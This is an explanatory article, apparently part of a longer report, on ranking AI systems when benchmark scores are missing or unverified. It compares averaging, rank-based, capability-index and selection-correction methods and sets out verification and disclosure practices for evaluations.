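Comparing systems two at a time on the tests they share can fail to produce a ranking, because each system may beat one rival and lose to another. Kimi-Researcher averages 48.0 on the two tests it shares with o3, which averages 43.5. Across all five tests, o3 averages 53.0 and WebSailor-V2 averages 51.6. But WebSailor-V2 averages 52.2 on the two tests it shares with Kimi-Researcher, which averages 48.0.

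### Best and worst cases

Another approach is to calculate each system's average twice, first with every missing score set to 0 and then with every one set to 100. This assumes nothing about why the scores are missing, only that the recorded scores are right.

| System | Missing scores | Mean of available scores | Possible five-test mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| WebSailor-V2 | 0 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
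| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 1 | 47.1 | 37.7 to 57.7 |
| Kimi-Researcher | 3 | 48.0 | 19.2 to 79.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 18.8 | 3.8 to 83.8 |

Each missing score widens the range by 20 points, because each score is a fifth of the average. All three ranges include WebSailor-V2's 51.6, so the table can't show whether WebSailor-V2 is better or worse than any of these systems on average across the five tests.

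DeepResearch's four known scores sum to 188.4, and only its xbench score is missing. It would need 69.4 on xbench to match WebSailor-V2's five-benchmark average of 51.56 (5 × 51.56 − 188.4 = 69.4).

A score of 0 or 100 is very unlikely, so a reader might try a narrower range. OpenAI built DeepResearch on a version of o3, which scored 66.7 on xbench, and the highest score in that column is WebSailor-V2's 73.7. If DeepResearch's score lies between the two, its average is between 51.0 and 52.4. The averages are still too close to rank the systems, and the range depends on a guess about how DeepResearch would have done.

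### Combining ranks instead of scores

Averaging can also let a large lead on one test outweigh small losses on all the others. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by combining the systems' ranks rather than their scores, with a rule for systems that have no score on a test.

One method considers every complete ranking that agrees with the known results. On xbench, WebSailor-V2 beat o3, but DeepResearch has no score. DeepResearch could have come first, second or third, so there are three possible rankings, and the method gives them equal weight. Under the Borda count, a voting rule, a system earns one point for each rival it beats. DeepResearch would earn 2, 1 or 0 points, so it gets the average, 1.

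| System | BrowseComp-EN | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench | GAIA | HLE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-V2 | 0 | 1 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 | 6.67 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 4.33 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

WebSailor-V2 ranks first, although o3 has a higher average on the same five tests. DeepResearch has no xbench score, but WebSailor-V2 would stay first wherever DeepResearch had placed on that test. The missing score could change second place, because DeepResearch would overtake o3 if it had come first on xbench.

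To check the method, Himmi and colleagues removed scores at random from real benchmark results and compared the new rankings with the original ones. With 5 to 40 percent of the scores removed, their method's rankings stayed closer to the originals than rankings based on averages did, with a correlation more than 10 points higher. The two kinds of ranking agreed only weakly with each other, so the choice of method mattered a lot.

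However, random removal is the easiest case. The rule treats a system with no score as equally likely to have finished in any place, which gives developers a reason to skip tests they expect to do badly on. In the example, DeepResearch gets one point for xbench without taking it, but would have got none for finishing last.

Five tests are also too few for firm conclusions. Himmi and colleagues calculate a margin for the share of comparisons that one system wins against another:

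c = √(−ln δ ÷ 2z)

Here z is the number of comparisons and δ is the accepted risk of error. WebSailor-V2 beat DeepResearch on three of the four tests they share, a win rate of 0.75. With z at 4 and δ at 5 percent, the margin is 0.61, far too wide to rule out an even match at 0.5. A system with the same win rate would need about 24 comparisons to rule that out. The method can do better with results for individual questions, which supply many more comparisons, but those results are often unpublished for closed systems.

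### Estimating one ability from many tests

Schools face a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. A statistical model can estimate each pupil's ability and each exam's difficulty together if enough pupils have taken more than one exam. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to AI systems and led to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The current formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, predicts a model's score on a benchmark as a share between 0 and 1:

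expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The constant e is about 2.718. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

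Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI. The fitting procedure instead starts from the known scores and finds the values of C, D and α that fit them best, with a 90 percent interval for each model. Missing scores don't enter the calculation. The estimate allows for the difficulty of each test, so a model that has taken only hard tests is not penalised.

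The main assumption behind Epoch AI's ECI is that one number can describe a model's ability. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI even if they are very good in their own field, which is a particular concern for web research agents. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found that only 7.6 percent of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. After they removed near-duplicates and the models and benchmarks with the fewest scores, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, with scores for 23.3 percent of the pairs.

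Two numbers per model were enough to predict most of the scores in this smaller table. One was general capability, and the other separated benchmarks by subject, with coding and long documents towards one end and web search and competition mathematics towards the other. BrowseComp-ZH and xbench were among the five benchmarks furthest towards the web-search end, so a single general score probably fits them less well than it fits most benchmarks.

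The ECI also requires a model to have at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, after adjustment for guessing and known errors. Of the five benchmarks in the WebSailor-V2 table, only HLE is among the 59 listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, so none of the systems there could get an ECI from that table alone.

When a model has several scores on the same benchmark, for example at different reasoning efforts, Epoch AI uses the highest one in the ECI to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This has the same effect as a developer publishing only its best result, and it favours a model tested at six settings over a web product that someone tested once by hand. A model's highest scores on different benchmarks may also come from different settings, in which case its ECI score doesn't describe the model at any single setting.

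Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict the missing scores. When they tested their method on known scores that they had hidden, the median error was 4.6 points. That is accurate enough to decide whether a test is worth running, but it would not settle the comparison between WebSailor-V2 and DeepResearch, which depends on whether a score is above or below 69.4.

Such checks can use only published scores. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), which tests another prediction method on benchmark tables, excludes the naturally missing scores because there is no true value to compare with. If developers tend to withhold poor results, the predictions could be accurate for every hidden score and still be too high for the naturally missing ones.

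### Modelling why scores are missing

Economists have a method for data that are missing not at random. For example, a bank sees repayments only from people it lent to. James Heckman's 1979 model uses one equation for whether a result becomes visible and another for the result itself, and estimates the correlation ρ between their unexplained parts. If ρ is positive, the visible results are better than the missing ones would have been, so the model lowers its estimates for the missing ones.

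Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested a Heckman correction on artificial data with known answers. Where data were scarce and ρ was 0.9, 90 percent intervals contained the true value 64 percent of the time without the correction and 89 percent of the time with it. But the correction needed a variable that affects whether a result is visible but not the result itself. Without such a variable, the corrected intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

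Howe also applied the model to published benchmark results, where he had no such variable. In 8 of 13 cases, the estimate of ρ reached its limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the data could not determine it. The other estimates differed in sign, with 0.87 for one pair of image tests and −0.90 for machine translation. He suggests conference page limits or test release dates as possible variables.

Some methods of correcting a ranking for missing scores need a variable that affects whether a score is published but is otherwise unrelated to the score. For closed systems, the availability of an API strongly affects whether outsiders publish a score, but it would probably fail the second condition, because companies have kept some of their strongest settings off the API and because the access route can itself change the score. An outage on the planned test day would be a better variable, but few testers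 record outages.

### A wrong score stays wrong

All of these methods treat the recorded scores as correct. But the 51.5 for DeepResearch on BrowseComp-EN, for example, could be 5 points too high because of a favourable harness or a lucky run. It is not unusual for two testers' results to differ by that much.

| Result for DeepResearch | With 51.5 | With 46.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four shared tests (WebSailor-V2: 46.0) | 47.1 | 45.9 |
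| Possible five-test mean | 37.7 to 57.7 | 36.7 to 56.7 |
| xbench score needed to match WebSailor-V2 | 69.4 | 74.4 |
| Borda points | 4 | 3 |

A different system now wins the comparison on shared tests. The score needed on xbench rises above every score in that column, and DeepResearch drops one place, behind o3, on BrowseComp-EN. Nothing in the calculations indicates that the 51.5 was wrong.

The ECI has the same weakness. Suppose the developer of the model with an ECI of 150, which should score 59 percent on WeirdML, publishes a score of 64. Judged by that benchmark alone, the model's ECI would be 2.6 points too high. Accurate scores on other benchmarks would dilute the error, but if all of the model's scores were too high in the same way, they would be consistent with one another and the fit would look good. The 90 percent interval might not widen, because it reflects only how much the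 scores scatter. Fourteen of the index's 59 benchmarks, mostly older ones, rely on developer-reported scores.

Epoch AI corrects one kind of faulty input, scores from the old, faulty version of FrontierMath Tier 4. It rescales them as if 60 percent were the maximum, so 30 percent becomes 50 percent. It can do this because reviewers checked the problems and counted the faulty ones. Most self-reported and hand-run scores can't be corrected this way because nobody has measured their error.

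## How much weight should an unrepeatable or unverified score get?

An unrepeatable or unverified score can be good evidence that a system did something once, but it is usually poor evidence that the system is better than a close rival. Some people who compile comparison tables therefore leave such scores out, some include them with a label, and some include them but assume a larger margin of error.

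### Leaving unverified scores out

ARC Prize recognises only scores that it has verified on its own hidden tasks. When it announced this programme, called ARC Prize Verified, it said that developers and other testers often use different tasks and prompts, so readers can't compare their scores fairly.

The rules for commercial models come from ARC Prize's testing policy:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
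| Who runs the test? | ARC Prize itself, with code that anyone can inspect |
| On which tasks? | A "semi-private" set that ARC Prize doesn't publish |
| By which access route? | An API, with an agreement that the company will keep no data |
| Whose models? | Those of trusted companies whose commercial APIs bring in more than $10 million a month |
| With which tools? | None, unless the published settings list them |
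| How many runs? | One, costing at most $10,000 |
| What does ARC Prize publish? | Scores, costs and settings, model outputs from its public testing, and replays of ARC-AGI-3 games |
| When? | Within 30 days of the model's release, or of the end of the test if the model is already public |

ARC Prize set the revenue requirement because a company with many paying customers has a commercial reason to build a model that does more than solve ARC puzzles. The rule also excludes small companies, however good their models are. They can use a separate community leaderboard, but ARC Prize doesn't normally verify the scores there. Testing each model only once saves money, but the leaderboard then can't show how much a score would vary between runs.

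Developers of open-source systems can submit a program for ARC Prize to run. ARC Prize compares the scores on public and hidden tasks for the submissions it selects, and accepts a result if the two scores differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. These limits allow for differences in difficulty between the two sets, but 15 points is generous for ARC-AGI-3, on which several leading models scored below 10 percent in the first half of 2026. A system that scored 13 percent on the public games and zero on the hidden ones would be within the limit.

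In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) bases the headline claims on data that include unverified scores and uses a smaller set without them as a check. Amin compares published SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores for 34 models to test whether models that are good at programming are also good at science. The correlation between the two scores is 0.72 for all 34 models. It is 0.65 for a core set of 23, which excludes the unverified scores and extra versions of the same model.

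The check suggests that the overall pattern doesn't depend on the unverified scores. It can't show how much those scores changed the result, because the core set leaves out other models too. Excluding models also made the estimate less precise. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent interval for the correlation widens from about 0.50 to 0.85 for the full set to about 0.32 to 0.84 for the core set. The remaining scores may not be independent, since Amin notes that most scores for leading models come from their developers.

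Excluding unrepeatable or unverified scores can also leave out the strongest systems, because a ranking of verified scores covers only the systems that testers could reach. A table limited to API tests would have left out Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's record on FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI has no scores on its own benchmarks for models that companies use only internally, because it can't run them.

### Including them with a label

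On its benchmark hub, Epoch AI separates its own results from those it collects elsewhere and cites a source for each collected score. Readers can open full logs for most of Epoch AI's own tests, but for other people's tests they have only what the testers published.

The hub's notes include an unusually large disagreement. Anthropic reported 65 percent on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55 percent over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI later checked eight other models and found no difference above 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the 10-point gap to different test settings but can't tell which ones, because testers often don't report their prompts or randomness settings. Leaving out Anthropic's score would have hidden the disagreement, and with it the evidence that something about the test greatly affects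 the score.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared database that held more than 200,000 results by May 2026. Each record can include who ran the test (the developer, an outside party or the record's contributor), whether the score came from a document or directly from a test run, and which hosted service or local software ran the model. These fields suit API and local tests, but the details of a hand-run test, such as the mode selected on a chat page, would probably have to go in the space for additional information.

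Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a stricter standard would exclude many existing results, so the labels are often blank. In 98 percent of the entries, the service that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown. The database also keeps conflicting scores. LLaMA 65B, an older model, has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the MMLU benchmark because two testers used different harnesses.

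A label warns readers about a score but doesn't show how far off it might be. The label can also get lost when someone copies the score into another table, or mislead readers if it covers too much. Li and colleagues, for example, used the same mark for hand-run and copied scores in their WebSailor-V2 table.

### Assuming a larger margin of error

A larger margin of error keeps a doubtful score in the comparison but gives it less influence. ARC Prize's limits for open-source systems and Anthropic's 3-point margin for long programming tasks are rough versions of this. Comparison tables rarely give each score a margin that reflects who measured it and how.

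The main difficulty is choosing the size of the margin. A margin that is too small changes nothing, and readers can't tell any two systems apart if it is too large. Using one margin for all self-reported scores would also be unfair to developers who publish transcripts and settings. A margin that shrinks as a developer discloses more would be fairer and reward openness, but someone would have to justify each reduction.

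The weight depends on what the table of scores is for. A database should keep doubtful scores and label them, since readers can filter them out later but can't recover scores that nobody recorded. A public ranking should rank only scores measured under common rules and list the others alongside, unranked, so that the strongest systems aren't left out. Someone choosing between two systems needs an estimate of the error in their scores.

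### An error budget for a six-point lead

Suppose system A scores 72 percent and system B scores 66 percent, each on 1,000 questions. If chance in the choice of questions is the only source of error, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 1,000 + 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

The 95 percent interval for A's lead runs from about 2 to 10 points, so A looks clearly better.

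Now suppose the testers ran A through an API and B on a chat page. If the change in access route shifts scores by an amount that varies between products, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and this error is independent of the others, the standard error becomes √(2.1² + 4²), or about 4.5 points. The interval now runs from about −3 to 15 points, so B could be as good as A or better.

Asking more questions hardly helps:

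| Questions per system | Sampling error | Sampling error and route | 95 percent interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 | 7.7 | −9 to 21 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 4.5 | −3 to 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 4.1 | −2 to 14 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.0 | −2 to 14 |

Adding questions reduces only the sampling error. If the 4-point spread stays the same, a 6-point lead would remain uncertain even with an unlimited number of questions, because every question given to B goes through the same chat page.

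The 4 points are illustrative, because the gaps that researchers have measured between chat pages and APIs vary too much by product and test to give one general figure. A reader can instead work out how large the spread would have to be to change the conclusion. Here, A's lead stops being significant at the usual 5 percent level once the spread exceeds about 2.3 points, so anyone who calls A better is assuming that the spread from the access route is smaller than that.

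The calculation also assumes that the chat page is as likely to raise a score as to lower it. If chat products tend to score lower, as Wang and colleagues found, part of A's lead probably comes from being tested through the API, and the interval should move down. If A had been tested on a chat page instead, its lead would be more convincing.

Other uncertainties can go into the budget in the same way if they are independent. Adding a 3-point spread for different harnesses would raise the standard error from 4.5 to 5.4 points. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that common ways of analysing benchmark results can fail to measure uncertainty accurately. A margin that covers only sampling error clearly has this problem when it is printed beside scores obtained by different routes.

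The most effective way to reduce the route error is to test both systems by the same route. If B has no API, the testers can run A on its own chat page. This compares two chat products rather than two models, but that may be the comparison the reader needs.

### Which claims a weak score can support

Anyone who has a system's transcript can check whether it solved a particular problem, such as proving a theorem, even if the developer ran the test and has since withdrawn the system. But the transcript may not show whether the system found the answer online or how many failed attempts the testers left out. It is therefore safer to claim that the system produced the solution than that it can reliably solve such problems unaided.

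Secret questions make even this check difficult. Epoch AI shows models' work on only the 10 public FrontierMath questions in its logs, so readers have to trust Epoch AI about the others.

A claim that one AI system is better than another needs matched test conditions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to always grade different systems' answers by the same rules, but says they may adapt the prompts to each system if they want to know the best each can do. When a table compares two developers' scores, readers often can't confirm even that the grading was the same.

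A large difference between two scores can be meaningful even if the tests were run somewhat differently. On a short multiple-choice test, a 30-point lead is unlikely to come entirely from the access route or the wording of the prompts. That is much less certain on long tasks. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 at the highest reasoning effort rose by 36 points when ARC Prize changed the harness.

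The hardest claim to support is that a system always behaves safely. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* describes a test of five public chatbots on 61 questions about the infection. The researchers found unsafe or potentially misleading content in every chatbot's replies. This refutes any claim that one of them always gave safe advice, even though the researchers collected the replies over only five days and it may be impossible to reproduce them.

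A clean result would have shown much less. If a chatbot had given no unsafe replies to the 61 questions, its true rate on similar questions could have been as high as about 5 percent (3 ÷ 61, at 95 percent confidence). The test also did not cover other illnesses, long conversations or people who try to get around the safeguards. To show that unsafe behaviour is rare, testers need many questions and a wide range of situations.

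The developer's interest in the result also affects how much weight a score deserves. A company has little reason to invent a poor result for its own product, so such a result is more credible than a self-reported record high. In tests of dangerous abilities the incentive is reversed, because a low score helps the company argue that its model is safe to release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, points out that readers may be unable to tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out or get past the safeguards.

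### Matching the access route to the decision

An organisation buying a chat product for its staff may learn more from a hand-run test than from an API score, because the hand-run test measures the product the staff will use. A programmer building software on the API needs an API score, preferably for the exact dated version the software will use.

| Decision | Most useful test |
|---|---|
| Buying a chat product | A recent test on the same subscription plan and settings |
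| Building software on a model | A test through the API, with the programmer's own instructions and tools |
| Comparing the abilities of models | API tests with the same questions, grading and limits |
| Judging whether a model could help with an attack | A test with safeguards reduced and a serious effort to draw out the ability |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that test conditions reflect actual use as far as practical. Some medical researchers already test chatbots this way. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* compared five chatbots' nutrition advice through their official web pages and treated the product and its recorded settings, rather than the model alone, as the thing being tested.

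A score for a web product also goes out of date sooner. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* cautions that its findings describe what public chatbots produced during a defined period and are not a permanent ranking of the underlying models. For a buyer, a carefully run test of last year's product may be less useful than a small test of the current one.

A buyer could run that small test without outside help. Entering 100 questions from the organisation's own work into two fast chat products would take about four hours at the pace Wang and colleagues set for their program (200 entries at 72 seconds each), plus time for blind grading. The test would detect only large differences, but it would measure the right product on the right tasks. The buyer could repeat it before renewing the contract.

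### What a report should disclose

The most detailed standard for hand-run tests comes from medicine, in the CHART Collaborative's *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025). The group reviewed 137 early studies in which researchers asked chatbots for health advice or summaries of medical evidence. Fewer than 40 percent reported basic details such as the test date or the number of chats or prompts. Most also gave too little information to identify the model and chatbot.

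To decide what researchers should report, the group asked 531 people, including doctors, AI researchers, journal editors and patient representatives, to rate possible items in two rounds. A panel of 48 then settled the list in three meetings, and authors of earlier studies tried out the draft on published papers. The final checklist has 12 items with 39 parts. The parts that matter most for a hand-run score are:

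- the name, version and latest update of the model and chatbot
- the access route
- the day, month and year of each query, and the city and country
- whether the testers used separate chats for the prompts
- all the prompts and replies
- who judged the replies, and whether they knew which chatbot wrote them
- how the researchers chose the number of questions, and whether they checked if the answers could be reproduced

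A diagram that accompanies the checklist also has spaces for missing replies, repeated queries and discrepancies between runs. These details show how the testers handled failures and how consistent the product was.

CHART has no separate item for web search, memory, reasoning effort or the subscription plan's message limits. Researchers could complete the checklist without mentioning whether search was on, even though search can change a score by several points. For closed chat products, testers should also report these details and their rules for retries.

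McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts on what developers should disclose. Their standard calls for the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score. If an AI model graded the answers, the developer should also state whether anyone compared its grading with that of people or another model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

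*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and, in almost all cases, to give confidence intervals. Reuel and colleagues also ask testers who compare systems to explain how uncertainty about the set-up could affect the ranking.

A short note can carry much of this information. For an imaginary hand-run test, it might read:

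> Two testers in Leeds entered 200 questions into the System X chat page on 10–12 November 2026. They used the paid plan in "High" mode, with search and memory off, and started a new chat for each question. They retried only when no reply arrived. Three questions never got a reply and count as wrong. Two graders who did not know the product's name marked the answers. System X scored 142 out of 200, or 71 percent (the 95 percent interval for sampling error is 64 to 77). The testers have no financial ties to the developer. Full prompts and replies are available.

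With this note and the replies, readers can check the grading, count the three missing replies differently, and judge whether the product resembles the one they would use.

Some details have to stay private, such as questions that could help someone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show them to an independent organisation, such as a government AI safety institute, and include its statement in the report. ISED advises withholding a large part of a test set so that developers can't train models on it. With either measure, readers have to trust the organisation that saw the private material.

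Full disclosure doesn't make a poor test good. It does give readers a chance to notice that the test was poor.

### Early and supervised access

Disclosure can't produce an independent score for a system that outsiders can't use. Developers could let evaluators test the system before release, or in a supervised session where the developer provides the system but the evaluator controls the questions and collects the answers. Epoch AI's blind test of Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician worked roughly like this.

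Evaluators need the right to publish what they find. ARC Prize's 30-day deadline also covers models it tests before release, and its policy prevents sponsors from delaying the results. Without such a rule, a company could allow early testing and publish only the flattering scores.

Governments can also run blind tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports on a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. The programme will initially focus on models that handle both images and text, so it won't fill most of the gaps in current comparison tables.

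The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, is more cautious. It acknowledges that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add independence and supply missing expertise, but it recommends them "where appropriate". If each developer decides when outside testing is appropriate, outside evaluators may never see the results that most need checking.

One objection is cost. Outside evaluators often have little money, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, and it is still unclear whether smaller, cheaper versions of tests count as good practice. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating just the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Their estimate is conservative and excludes the extra cost of long agent tasks, repeated runs and human grading. Evaluators can't recheck everything,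 so they should probably start with scores that would change a ranking or a safety decision.

Paying for the tests creates a problem of independence. ARC Prize accepted donations from five AI companies when it announced its verification programme. It publicly names its donors, denies them access to its hidden tasks and keeps staff with a personal interest in a company out of decisions about testing that company. Three academics review its methods but don't check every result. These safeguards are better than a promise of neutrality, but an evaluator who publishes an unwelcome score could still lose funding or early access the next time.

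Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. This would make evaluators less dependent on the companies whose products they test. But the industry would still be paying, so people outside it should choose the evaluators and the tests. The fund would also need rules on access, because even a well-funded evaluator can't test a system its developer keeps closed.

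With early access, the version that users receive may also differ from the one the evaluator saw, as happened with OpenAI's o3 and Claude Mythos Preview. An access agreement should therefore let the evaluator rerun a sample of the questions after release, through the same route customers use, and publish both scores.
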